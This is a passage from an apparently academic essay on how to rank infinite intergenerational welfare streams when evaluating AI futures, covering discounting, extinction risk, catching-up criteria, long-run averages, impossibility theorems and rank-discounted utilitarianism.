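Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, makes an objection to these rankings that applies to every discount rate above zero, whereas some people would object only that 2.3% is too high. She calls a criterion a **dictatorship of the present** if, whenever it ranks a stream x above a stream y, there is a generation N such that replacing the levels after N in both streams with any other permitted levels leaves x above y. N can differ between pairs of streams.

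Discounted utilitarianism meets this definition because everyone after generation N has a combined weight of only $\beta^N$. That weight shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the gap between the two original scores stays fixed. Suppose levels must lie between 0 and 30. At $\beta = 0.5$, the levels of the first two generations are enough to rank early extinction above early sacrifice. Even if every generation from the third on had a level of 30, early sacrifice would score only 16.5, against 22.5 for early extinction.

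At $\beta = 0.9$ the ranking reverses, and the first 13 generations (390 years) determine it. Even if humanity in early sacrifice then died out, while the extinct world revived and lived at 30 for ever, the planner would still rank early sacrifice higher, by 13.7 to 13.3. A lower but still positive discount rate makes this cut-off later but does not remove it.

"Dictatorship" is arguably too strong a word for a criterion that gives every generation some weight. If two welfare streams are identical for a thousand generations, a discounting planner will choose between them based on what happens afterwards. Ng (2003) disputes the charge in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*.

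The charge also depends on Chichilnisky's assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, a large enough benefit to a remote generation can overturn a discounted ranking. At $\beta = 0.5$, raising generation 11's utility in the early sacrifice stream to about 17,400 would rank that stream above early extinction. It is doubtful that AI could ever make a life that good, but a planner who thinks it could has less reason to accept Chichilnisky's description.

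Her practical objection, which doesn't depend on the label, is that standard discounting makes projects like the safe disposal of nuclear waste hard to justify, even when many people clearly think them worthwhile. Disposal costs money now and brings benefits fifty or a hundred years later. Her own criterion adds a term for the long-run future to a discounted sum.

### The discount rate for consumption

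Economists who appraise policies usually discount consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, rather than well-being. The two rates can be very different. Write $\delta$ for the yearly rate at which the planner discounts utility, so that $\beta = e^{-30\delta}$ for a 30-year generation. Suppose people consume $c_0$ now and $c_t$ after $t$ years, and the planner considers taking a small amount from the present and returning a larger amount later. If the amount grows at a yearly rate $r$, the transfer breaks even when

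$$u'(c_0) = e^{-\delta t}\, e^{rt}\, u'(c_t),$$

where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one more unit of consumption. A common assumption is that $u'(c) = c^{-\eta}$. A 1% rise in consumption then lowers the value of a further unit by about $\eta$ per cent. If consumption grows at the rate $g$, so that $c_t = c_0 e^{gt}$, the break-even condition becomes

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

This is the standard **social discount rate**. Its first term depends on when people live, and its second on how much richer they are. Rank-based criteria give a related rate, in which Zuber and Asheim replace the weight on dates with one based on who is worse off.

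With $\eta = 2$ and growth of 1.75% a year, the second term is 3.5%. The two values of $\delta$ in the table, 0.35% and 2.3%, give discount rates of about 3.9% and 5.8%, a large difference for a project that lasts a century. Growth of 10% a year raises the second term to 20% and the two rates to about 20.4% and 22.3%. After thirty years of such growth, people consume about 20 times as much, and one more unit of consumption is worth about 1/400 of what it is worth today. Discounting utility at 2.3% halves that figure, a much smaller effect. Planners who disagree sharply about $\delta$ would therefore agree that people today should not make small sacrifices just to add to the consumption of people living through an AI boom.

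The same equation explains how a discounting planner can choose decline. If she can invest at a return $r$, consumption in her best plan grows at $g = (r-\delta)/\eta$, which is negative when $r$ is below $\delta$. Asheim and colleagues cite an economy, first analysed by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in which capital has to make up for a resource that is running out. Any positive discount rate there leads to a plan that undermines the well-being of far-future generations, possibly after an initial boom, even if the economy could have kept well-being from ever falling.

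The rate $r$ applies to small transfers between people who will exist in any case, and using it to evaluate extinction gives absurd results. Suppose the present generation consumes 1 unit, the next 20, the one after that 400, and so on, with $\eta = 2$ and $\delta = 0$. If we discount each generation's whole consumption at 20% a year, the next generation's 20 units are worth 20/400, or 1/20 of a unit today. The following generation's consumption is worth 1/400, and that of all future generations together is worth about 1/19. By this calculation, the present generation should accept certain extinction in exchange for consuming about 5% more.

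The mistake is to value every unit these people consume as if it were their last. Extinction also takes away their food, their health and the years they would have lived, which matter far more than one more luxury. A planner has to compare the full utility of their lives with the value she assigns to those lives not existing.

Neither the discount rate nor Koopmans' conditions determine that second value. As Bleichrodt and colleagues note, the conditions allow the planner to add any constant to $u$. This leaves $r$ unchanged, because $r$ depends only on the slope of $u$. But if non-existence is still valued at zero, adding a constant changes how much is lost when people cease to exist. Two planners can therefore agree on the discount rate for every public project and still disagree completely about how bad extinction would be.

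### When growth outruns discounting

A discounted sum over an endless future can still be infinite if utility grows fast enough. Let consumption multiply by a factor $G$ in each generation, and let $u(c) = c^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, the utility function that goes with $u'(c) = c^{-\eta}$ when $\eta$ is not 1. Each term in the sum is then $\beta G^{1-\eta}$ times the one before, so the sum is finite only if

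$$\beta\, G^{1-\eta} < 1.$$

Bleichrodt and colleagues interpret this kind of condition as impatience outpacing growth in utility. In yearly rates, the condition is $\delta > (1-\eta)g$ or, equivalently, that the social discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

When $\eta$ is above 1, the condition holds however fast the economy grows. Utility then approaches a ceiling, much as well-being levels off at 20 in the example streams. Logarithmic utility, the case $\eta = 1$, has no ceiling but rises slowly enough that the sum stays finite for any $\beta$ below 1.

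When $\eta$ is below 1, explosive growth requires the planner to discount utility heavily. With $\eta = 0.5$, she needs a discount rate above 5% a year if growth is 10% a year, and above 15% if growth is 30%. Even ordinary growth of 1.75% requires a rate above about 0.9%, which rules out $\beta = 0.9$. If the growth rate keeps rising without limit, no constant $\beta$ is small enough.

Two AI futures might grow at the same rate, with one giving every generation twice the consumption of the other. Strong Pareto ranks the one with more consumption higher, but the formula cannot do so if both totals are infinite.

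One remedy is to consider only streams with finite sums, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do in their theorem. Another is to require utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that Koopmans unknowingly committed himself to this by applying his conditions to every possible stream. A third is to raise $\delta$ until the sum converges. In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a participant describes Koopmans' finding that some discount rates cannot be used over an infinite horizon, because there would be no utility function to maximise. But raising $\delta$ for this reason is hard to defend, because a forecast of faster growth is not evidence that later people matter less.

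### The chance of extinction as a reason to discount

Ramsey thought no one should discount later enjoyments. In a line that Zuber and Asheim quote, he called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". A person may be free to be impatient about her own pension, but that does not justify giving a stranger's pain less weight just because the stranger will be born in 2150.

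The best-known reply is that without discounting, present generations would have to save too much. Zuber and Asheim report calculations by the economist James Mirrlees in which a planner who doesn't discount should have present generations save up to half of their net income. The philosopher John Rawls worried that utilitarianism could demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for the benefit of much richer ones. He accepted that discounting would partly correct this, but held that it has no ethical appeal of its own.

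If the worry is about taking from the poor to give to the rich, though, a higher $\eta$ addresses it directly. A higher $\delta$ gives later people less weight whether they are richer or poorer. It would protect the first generation in early sacrifice, but in boom then decline it would also help justify the first three generations leaving everyone after them at 4.

Ramsey's objection leaves room for one other ground, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already allowed for in the nineteenth century. Later people may never exist. Suppose each generation has a chance $\beta$ of being followed by another. Generation $t$ then exists with probability $\beta^{t-1}$. If non-existence counts as zero and the planner gives full weight to everyone who does exist, the expected total is

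$$u(x_1) + \beta u(x_2) + \beta^2 u(x_3) + \cdots,$$

which is the discounted sum again, with probabilities in place of impatience. This is **extinction discounting**. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, defended its discounting of future welfare this way.

A more careful version of the argument begins with a thought experiment due to the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. An impartial observer chooses between societies without knowing who in them she will be, and has an equal chance of being each person. In a society of a million people, that chance is one in a million. With infinitely many people, the chances cannot be equal, because they must add up to 1. Equal positive chances would add up to more than 1, and chances of zero would add up to zero.

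Extinction risk can avoid this problem. The observer can give everyone the same probability conditional on their generation existing, which makes the overall probability for a person in generation $t$ proportional to the chance that humanity lasts that long. Later generations then count for less only because they are less likely to exist. The probabilities add up to 1 only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, which may not be the case. If the population doubled every generation and faced a 10% risk of extinction each time, the expected size of each generation would be 1.8 times that of the last. The expected total would then be infinite, and the observer again couldn't assign equal probabilities. The argument also requires bounded utility, so that the expected sum is finite.

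This defence supports only very low discount rates. It covers hazards that no policy affects, such as supervolcanoes, large asteroids or the slow brightening of the sun. To justify $\beta = 0.9$, these hazards would have to pose a 10% chance of extinction in each generation. At that rate, humanity would have had about one chance in 38,000 of surviving the past three thousand years. Natural hazards suggest a $\beta$ closer to 0.99 or higher, at which early sacrifice and hard transition rank far above the other three streams.

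Extinction risk from AI may be much greater, but people can change it, so a planner must not build it into a fixed discount factor. Suppose every generation that exists has utility 20, and safety work could cut extinction risk from 10% to 1% per generation. Expected total utility rises from 20/0.1 = 200 to 20/0.01 = 2,000. A planner who used $\beta = 0.9$ for both options would see no benefit. Multiplying each total by its own $1-\beta$, as in the normalised formula, would also hide the benefit, because both options would score 20.

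A planner who also discounts for time alone, at 0.5 per generation, gets totals of about 36 and 40. She would give up little for a risk reduction that multiplies the expected number of future generations by ten.

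## Ranking without discounting: running totals, long-run averages and the impossibility results

A planner who gives every generation equal weight can't rank endless streams by adding up their welfare levels. The steady stream and the early-sacrifice stream both have infinite totals, although every generation after the first is twice as well off in the early-sacrifice stream. In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing the running totals at each date instead.

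### Running totals

Under the **catching-up criterion**, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as large from some date on:

$$x \succsim y \iff \text{for some } T^*,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \ \text{ for every } T \ge T^*.$$

The stricter **overtaking criterion**, as stated in *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025), ranks x above y only if the running total of x is strictly larger at every date after some point. The two criteria differ over streams whose totals keep meeting. The alternating world (20, 4, 20, 4, …) has running totals of 20, 24, 44, 48, …, while (4, 20, 4, 20, …) has 4, 24, 28, 48, …. Catching-up ranks the first world higher because its total is never lower. Overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the totals are equal after every second generation.

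For the five example streams, with linear utility, the running totals are as follows.

| Stream | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | After T (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sacrifice | 8 | 48 | 88 | 188 | 20T − 12 |
| Hard transition | 10 | 34 | 74 | 174 | 20T − 26 |
| Steady | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 10T |
| Boom then decline | 20 | 60 | 68 | 88 | 4T + 48 |
| Early extinction | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

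Both criteria rank the streams in the table's order, as does discounting at β = 0.99. The slowest reversal is between "steady" and "boom then decline". Their totals are equal after eight generations, and "steady" has the higher total from the ninth, after about 270 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

Criteria based on running totals can favour a transition that greatly harms the people who live through it, even if each later generation gains very little. Suppose that generation 2 falls from 10 to 4, as in the hard transition, but later generations rise only to 10.01. After 600 of those generations, or 18,000 years, their gains equal the loss, and from then on the running total exceeds steady's. Both criteria therefore favour the transition. Giving priority to the badly off through the shape of u lengthens the wait but does not change the ranking. With u(x) = √x, for example, the gains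 take about 735 generations to make up for the loss.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, identify two assumptions behind these criteria: that the planner can match each generation in one stream with a generation in the other, and that there is a natural order in which to count them. An example in the 2010 paper by Asheim and colleagues shows how much the order can matter. On the scale used here, the two streams are (28, 4, 20, 4, 20, …) and (4, 20, 4, 20, 4, …). The first stream's running total leads by 24, 8, 24, 8 and so on. If the generations of both streams are counted in a different order, starting with the second, fourth, first, sixth, third, eighth and fifth, the other stream leads by 16, 32, 8, 24, 8, 24 and so on, although no generation's welfare has changed.

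Time orders generations but not the people within one, so it is useful to know which comparisons hold in any order. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson 2022) states a principle called **Sum of Differences**, which subtracts one stream from the other, generation by generation, and ranks the first stream higher if the differences add up to a positive number or to infinity in any order. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, almost every proposal for extending impartial sums to infinite worlds implies this principle. Early sacrifice minus hard transition gives −2, 16, 0, 0, …, which adds up to 14 in any order. In each of the other nine pairs, one stream is ahead by a fixed amount in infinitely many generations and behind in only a few, so the sum is infinite in any order. The ranking in the table therefore doesn't depend on counting by date.

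### Long-run averages

Another approach is to divide each running total by the number of generations and see where the result settles:

$$\mu_\infty(x) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t.$$

This **long-run average**, which mathematicians call the Cesàro average, is 20 for both early sacrifice and hard transition, 10 for steady, 4 for boom then decline and 0 for early extinction. It ranks the first two equally even though the generations that lose out lose far less under early sacrifice. If a transition reduces total welfare by C units, it lowers the average over T generations by C/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows, however large C is. A thousand generations at zero followed by permanent abundance at 20 would also score 20. If the abundance were at 20.01, the average would rank that future above early sacrifice.

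The long-run average can stay the same even when every generation gains. If generation t gains 1/t of a unit, the total gain is infinite, but the average doesn't change. Ord compares the ordinary sum to a camera sensor washed out by a bright scene, and the average to a dark filter that removes the glare but hides fine detail. Running totals keep more of the detail. If two long-run averages differ, the gap between the running totals grows without limit, and catching-up gives the same ranking as the averages. If the averages are equal, catching-up may still distinguish the two futures, as it does with early sacrifice and hard transition, which differ by 14 units.

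Nakamura derives the average from five conditions: finite anonymity, continuity, one-generation additivity, a weak Pareto condition and **mean consistency**. Under one-generation additivity, adding the same amount to one generation's level in both streams doesn't change their ranking. The Pareto condition applies only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount, and it then requires the change to count as an improvement. Mean consistency concerns pairs of streams in which every generation after the first T is given the average level of the first T. If one modified stream is at least as good as the other for every large enough T, the same must hold for the original streams.

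The proof uses the earlier result that moving welfare between two generations makes a stream no better or worse if their total stays the same. Suppose x has a higher long-run average than y. For large T, the first T generations of x also have a higher average than those of y. The planner can redistribute welfare among the first T generations of y until each is worse off than its counterpart in x by the same amount. In the cut versions of the streams, everyone after T is worse off by that amount too, so the cut version of x is better. Mean consistency extends this ranking to the full streams.

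Continuity prevents the losses during a transition from counting against it in the ranking. If everyone in the hard transition gained any positive amount of welfare, however small, its long-run average would exceed that of early sacrifice, so it would rank higher. Continuity then requires that the hard transition be at least as good as early sacrifice even without the gain. A planner who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to reject continuity, which otherwise looks like a harmless technical condition.

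Some streams have no long-run average. Suppose that eras of abundance and poverty alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, with one generation at 20, two at 4, four at 20, eight at 4 and so on. The average then keeps swinging between about 9.3 and 14.7. Running totals can't rank this world against steady, which is at 10. Nakamura shows that a ranking which satisfies full additive independence and the other four conditions must give such a stream a value between the two extremes. His proof that such rankings exist uses the **axiom of choice**, the principle in set theory that one member can be selected from each of infinitely many non-empty sets, even without a rule for selecting them. Whether the proof could avoid the axiom is an open question.

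When he assumes only one-generation additivity, he gives explicit functions. A cautious one uses the lowest value to which the average keeps returning, and a generous one uses the highest, after allowing for regular cycles. The cautious function ranks the world of doubling eras below the steady world, while the generous function ranks it above. Both are usable, but the planner has to choose between them on other grounds.

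### What no ranking can do

Catching-up satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity, but it is incomplete, meaning that it cannot rank some pairs of welfare streams. Economists have spent sixty years studying whether another formula could rank them.

Peter Diamond proved the first impossibility result in 1965: a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity can't be continuous, if welfare can take any value in an interval and a change counts as small when it is small for every generation. To see why, suppose every fraction from 4 to 20 occurs as some generation's welfare level, and one generation rises from 4 to 20. Strong Pareto makes the new stream better. Now suppose finitely many of its levels are rearranged so that the generation that originally had 4 gets 4.01, the one that had 4.01 gets 4.02, and so on up to the one that had 19.99, which gets 20.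 By finite anonymity, the rearranged stream is as good as the improved one, but it differs from the original by at most 0.01 in any generation. Smaller steps shrink this difference towards zero, so continuity implies that the improved stream is no better than the original, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

Dropping continuity doesn't make a numerical formula possible. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no social welfare function satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if each generation can have only one of two levels. Such a function would require more non-overlapping intervals than the number line can hold. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \dots$. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n lives at 20 if $q_n$ is less than r, and at 4 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with one of the generations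 at 4 raised to 20. Under Strong Pareto, z(r) has a higher score than x(r), which leaves an interval between the two scores.

Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has infinitely many more generations at 20 than x(r). If necessary, one swap moves the extra 20 in z(r) to one of those generations, and x(s) is then better than z(r) by Strong Pareto. The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own interval, and no two overlap, so each interval must contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function can't exist.

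A complete ranking can still exist without scores, as in the alphabetical ordering of generations mentioned earlier, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that one exists that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He began with the comparisons that these two conditions settle. Szpilrajn's lemma guarantees that any consistent but incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one. Informally, the planner picks an unranked pair, settles it either way, adds whatever comparisons transitivity requires, and repeats. There are too many pairs for any rule to describe all of these decisions, so the proof relies on the axiom of choice to make them.

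Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) confirmed this with different proofs. Zame showed that such a ranking would produce sets that cannot be assigned a consistent probability. The coin-tossing argument below illustrates the idea.

Suppose a coin toss sets each generation's welfare at 20 for heads and 4 for tails, and a planner with a complete ranking compares the resulting stream with its mirror image, which has a 4 for every 20 and a 20 for every 4. By symmetry, she is as likely to prefer the stream as the mirror image. Swapping finitely many generations never changes her preference, and a theorem in probability gives any event with that property a chance of either 0 or 1. The two preferences are equally likely and can't both hold, so each must have a chance of 0, and she is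 indifferent with probability 1. But if she is indifferent about a stream that starts with tails, changing that first toss to heads improves the stream and worsens its mirror image, so she now prefers the stream. Half of all streams start with heads, so she should prefer the stream at least half the time. This contradicts the chance of 0, so her preference cannot have a probability.

In one model of set theory, no complete ranking satisfies both conditions. Every set of real numbers in this model can be measured, and so has a consistent probability. The model lacks the full axiom of choice but keeps the weaker version that suffices for almost all of economics.

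Ord's own method would complete the ranking with an **ultrafilter**, a rule that classifies every set of dates as large or small, with exactly one of any set and its complement counting as large. One stream is better than another if its running total is higher on a large set of dates. The ranking of the two alternating worlds therefore depends on whether the odd or the even dates count as large. If the odd dates do, the world that starts with abundance is better by 16 units, and if the even dates do, the worlds are equally good. Nothing about either world supports one answer over the other, and nobody can specify an ultrafilter in full. If the planner accepts only the rankings that hold for every ultrafilter, she ends up with the overtaking criterion again.

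Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, prove that complete rankings satisfying Strong Pareto and finite anonymity can exist even where no such ultrafilters exist. These rankings therefore need less of the axiom of choice than Ord's completed method. Fatalini and Serafin consider the two conditions attractive enough to justify the set theory, whereas Zame and Lauwers would exclude such rankings from economics. Svensson's theorem establishes that the two conditions are consistent with completeness. But a planner can't consult a ranking that nobody can write down, so an incomplete explicit criterion is more useful for choosing an AI policy.

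### Alternating worlds

Some people think it arbitrary that catching-up prefers (20, 4, 20, 4, …) to (4, 20, 4, 20, …) just because its first good generation comes sooner. Fixed-step anonymity makes the two equally good and, unlike strong anonymity, is compatible with Strong Pareto. Fatalini and Serafin cite a general test: a group of reorderings is compatible with Strong Pareto exactly when repeating any of them eventually returns each generation to its original place. Such a reordering cannot make some generation better off and none worse off, because the levels along that generation's route would rise at the first step and never fall, yet the route has to end at the level where it started.

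The **fixed-step catching-up criterion** compares running totals only at the end of each block of k generations, for some fixed k. With blocks of two, the alternating worlds have equal totals of 24, 48, 72 and so on.

In the example by Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, adding a shared first generation at level 4 breaks the tie and so violates stationarity, which is also a result of comparing totals in blocks. The extra generation moves every block boundary by one place, so each boundary now falls just after a good generation in one world and just after a bad one in the other. Other block lengths don't help, because every second boundary still falls on an even date. Ordinary catching-up avoids the problem because a shared first generation delays every gap between the totals by one date without changing its size.

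Few AI futures are cyclical enough for phase to matter. In the example streams, the transition to advanced AI happens once, and after it one stream is permanently ahead or the two are the same. A civilisation that repeatedly built powerful AI, collapsed when the machines failed and recovered would come closer. So would a series of new technologies that each impoverished one generation before enriching the next. Even in these cases, phase matters only if the two options have the same long-run average. The cycle (4, 20, 4, 20, …) averages 12, so its running total stays ahead of steady's from the fourth generation on. The cycles would also have to continue for ever with the same length. If they eventually gave way to the same stable world in both options, only finitely many generations would differ and the planner could add up the differences. The permanent lock-in that Forethought describes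 would end the cycles in this way if it led to the same outcome in both options.

### Which weaker conditions a formula can satisfy

Basu and Mitra's result depends on Strong Pareto, under which a future is better if at least one generation gains and none loses. Later authors have studied how far this condition must be weakened before a numerical function becomes possible. The table combines results collected in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) with those reported by Dubey and Laguzzi. In every row, no generation loses and the function must satisfy finite anonymity.

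| Generations that must gain before the stream counts as better | When a function exists |
|---|---|
| At least one | Never |
| Infinitely many | Never |
| A share that keeps returning above some positive level | Never |
| A share that stays above some positive level from some date on | If finitely many welfare levels are possible |
| All but finitely many | If the possible levels contain no copy of the integers |
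| All | If the possible levels contain no copy of the integers |

The share in the third and fourth rows is the proportion of the first n generations that gain, as n increases. A copy of the integers is a set of levels arranged like …, −1, 0, 1, …, with no lowest or highest member. A continuous scale from 0 to 1 contains such a set, for example …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, but the whole numbers from 0 to 30 do not. The new result is in the row for all but finitely many generations, whose condition is called **almost weak Pareto**. Dubey and Laguzzi also show that if the levels contain a copy of the integers, every complete ranking that satisfies this condition and finite anonymity is, like Svensson's, impossible to describe.

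Measuring welfare in whole steps is not much of a restriction, because nobody can measure it precisely. But the functions it allows are poor guides to policy. An older one, from Dubey and Mitra (2011), takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest welfare levels in the stream. With equal weights, the early extinction stream scores 15, more than any of the other four, because it contains the best-off generation.

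Dubey and Laguzzi's function also satisfies stationarity and strong anonymity. For whole-number levels from zero upwards, it counts the generations at the lowest level and ranks the stream with fewer of them higher. If the counts are equal, it compares the next level, stopping when it reaches a level that occurs infinitely often in both streams. It ranks steady first, followed by early sacrifice, hard transition, boom then decline and early extinction. A single generation at 8 puts permanent abundance below permanent stagnation. The boom also does nothing to raise a stream's rank, since (20, 20, 20, 4, 4, …) ties with (4, 4, 4, …).

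On a continuous scale, the requirements have to be weaker. In 2021 Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra conjectured that no social welfare function could satisfy finite anonymity, stationarity, monotonicity and restricted dominance together. **Monotonicity** means that raising some levels and lowering none never makes a stream worse. **Restricted dominance** requires (a, b, b, …) to be worse than (b, b, b, …) whenever a is below b, so a sacrifice by the first generation that benefits nobody must count as a loss. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2026) refutes the conjecture with an explicit function.

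Their function works through a list of thresholds that includes every fraction between 0 and 1. At each threshold it counts the generations below. The first threshold at which two streams' counts differ decides their ranking, and the stream with fewer generations below ranks higher. If 30 on the example scale corresponds to 1, the list begins with 15, 10, 20, 22.5 and 7.5. Early sacrifice has one generation below 15, hard transition has two, and each of the other streams has infinitely many, so early sacrifice ranks first and hard transition second. Later thresholds put steady above boom then decline, and early extinction last.

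This is the same order that running totals give, but only because of where the list begins. If 7.5 came first, hard transition would rank below steady, because it has one generation below 7.5 and steady has none. With the original list, (15, 15, 15, …) is better than (14.9, 30, 30, …), so a loss of a tenth of a unit to one generation outweighs a doubling of welfare for every later generation. The score also jumps at every threshold, and there are thresholds everywhere along the scale. Dubey and colleagues offer the function as a counterexample, to show that the earlier impossibility result depended on limiting such jumps. It serves that purpose well but would make a bad policy rule. Weighting generations by rank also keeps strong anonymity, and it avoids an arbitrary list of thresholds.

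### If the future is finite

An obvious reply to these theorems is that humanity won't last for ever. If a planner knew that humanity would end after generation T whatever she did, she could add up the welfare of all T generations. The sum gives every stream a score, rises when any generation's welfare rises and treats all generations equally, so none of the impossibility results applies.

The choice of T still matters when T is small. A model that ended after 200 years would cover fewer than seven generations and rank boom then decline above steady, because the boom's lead takes eight generations to disappear. Any end date from the ninth generation on gives the same order as the catching-up criterion.

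But nobody knows the end date, and Ord explains how this uncertainty can make the expected totals infinite again. If there is any chance that the future is endless, even one in a million, the expected totals of steady and early sacrifice are both infinite. They can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out. Suppose generation t has a 1/t chance of existing. The chance of surviving for ever is then zero, but the expected number of generations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

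Even a constant extinction risk can make the expected number of generations infinite if its size is unknown. With a risk of h per generation, the expected number of generations is 1/h. If the planner thinks every value of h between 0 and 10% is equally likely, values from 1% to 10% contribute about 23 generations to her expectation. Values from 0.1% to 1% are only a tenth as likely but imply futures about ten times as long, so they contribute another 23, as does each successive tenfold-lower range. These contributions add up to an infinite expectation, although each positive value of h implies a finite expected future.

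Comparing differences still works in many of these cases. If both options give generation t the same chance $p_t$ of existing, and non-existence counts as zero, the planner can add up $p_t(x_t - y_t)$ across generations. Early sacrifice beats hard transition by $16p_2 - 2p_1$, whatever the later generations' chances of existing. With $p_t = 1/t$, steady is still ahead of boom then decline in the long run, but from the seventy-fifth generation on instead of the ninth. Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a general version of this method, which lets a planner ignore every part of an infinite world whose probabilities her choice doesn't change.

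A constant and known risk also makes it possible to rank the alternating worlds. If each generation has a chance β of being followed by another, the world that starts with abundance is better by 16(1 − β + β² − …) = 16/(1 + β), or about 8 units when β is close to 1, because its good generations are slightly more likely to exist. If instead $p_t = 1/t$, the differences add up to about 11 in date order, but adding them in another order can give any total. Sum of Differences, extended to probabilities, therefore does not rank that pair.

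Tarsney and Wilkinson think the hardest remaining cases are options whose effects are certain to be finite but have no upper limit. For example, a project might have a one-half chance of creating 2 units of welfare, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected gain, so the expected gain is infinite even though the actual gain must be finite. A planner who was certain that humanity would die out could still face such a choice.

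## Weighting generations by rank instead of date

Discounting by date protects poor generations from heavy sacrifices only if the poor come first. If a boom is followed by decline, the poor come last, and the discount gives their welfare less weight. Zuber and Asheim propose discounting by a generation's rank in welfare instead, starting from the worst-off. Economists already measure inequality within a country in a similar way. For example, the social welfare function behind the Gini index ranks people by income and gives more weight to those at the bottom.

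### Sorting first, then discounting

**Rank-discounted utilitarianism** rearranges a stream from worst-off to best-off before applying the weights. Write $x_{[1]}$ for the lowest level in the stream, $x_{[2]}$ for the next lowest and so on. The score is

$$W(x) = (1-\beta)\sum_{r=1}^{\infty}\beta^{r-1}u(x_{[r]}), \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

This is the discounted utilitarian formula with ranks in place of dates. Early sacrifice (8, 20, 20, …) is already in ascending order, so its score at $\beta = 0.5$ with linear utility is 14 under both criteria. Hard transition (10, 4, 20, 20, …) is reordered to (4, 10, 20, 20, …) and scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.5. Moving the 4 to any other position in the stream would leave the score at 9.5, because the sorted list would be the same.

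Boom then decline, like the alternating world, has no worst-to-best order, because its first 20 would come after infinitely many 4s. Zuber and Asheim handle such streams with the long-run floor $\ell$, which is the level that the worst generations of the distant future settle at (in mathematical terms, the lower limit of the stream). The floor is 20 for early sacrifice and hard transition, 10 for steady, 4 for boom then decline and 0 for early extinction. If $n$ generations live below the floor, where $n$ may be infinite, the extended formula is

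$$W(x) = u(\ell) + (1-\beta)\sum_{r=1}^{n}\beta^{r-1}\bigl(u(x_{[r]})-u(\ell)\bigr).$$

The score starts at the utility of the floor and falls for each generation below it. Hard transition scores 20 − 0.5 × 16 − 0.25 × 10 = 9.5, as before. Generations above the floor add nothing, so boom then decline scores 4 and early extinction scores 0. Asheim and colleagues define this criterion equivalently as the lowest date-discounted score of any reordering of the stream. For boom then decline, moving the three generations at 20 later and later brings its date-discounted score arbitrarily close to 4.

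The zero weight above the floor follows from milder conditions, so it isn't an arbitrary choice. By finite anonymity, early extinction (30, 30, 0, 0, …) is exactly as good as a stream in which the two generations at 30 come after a thousand generations at 0. Raising everyone after those thousand generations to 30 can't make the stream worse. The resulting stream never falls, so its score is the ordinary discounted one, $30\beta^{1000}$, which is practically zero. Replacing a thousand with larger numbers brings this upper limit arbitrarily close to zero, so early extinction can't score above zero. A planner who wants to give the two good generations some weight must therefore give up finite anonymity, discounting on streams that never fall, or the principle that raising levels never makes a stream worse.

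### The conditions behind the criterion

Zuber and Asheim prove that a ranking satisfies every condition in the last column of this table exactly when it has the extended form, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and some continuous, increasing $u$.

| Condition | Discounting by date | Discounting by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | All streams | All streams |
| Continuity | All streams | All streams |
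| Monotonicity | All streams | All streams |
| Restricted dominance | Holds | Holds |
| Separable present | All streams | Only streams that never fall |
| Separable future | All streams | Only streams that never fall |
| Koopmans' stationarity postulate | All streams | Only streams that never fall |
| Strong anonymity | Fails | All streams |

The two criteria differ in the last four rows. Without strong anonymity, and with the other three conditions applied to every stream, the theorem gives discounted utilitarianism again.

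The proof first applies Koopmans' argument to streams that never fall, which produces a sum with weights $1, \beta, \beta^2$ and so on. Strong anonymity then implies that any stream that can be sorted from worst to best has the same score as its sorted version. An argument like the one about early extinction covers the remaining streams.

Restricting separability lets a planner hold both judgements in Zuber and Asheim's earlier example, preferring (1, 4, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, …) but (2, 2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 4, 2, 2, …). With linear utility and $\beta = 0.6$, the first two streams score 3.16 and 3.08. In the second comparison, the generation at 4 is above the floor of 2, so its gain adds nothing to the score, and (2, 2, 2, 2, …) scores 2 while (1, 4, 2, 2, …) scores 1.6. Any $\beta$ above one half gives the same two rankings.

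### How the example streams rank

Zuber and Asheim apply their criterion to growth models and the climate debate, not to AI. The criterion's scores for the five example streams follow from its formula, again with linear utility.

| Stream | By date, β = 0.5 | By rank, β = 0.1 | By rank, β = 0.5 | By rank, β = 0.9 |
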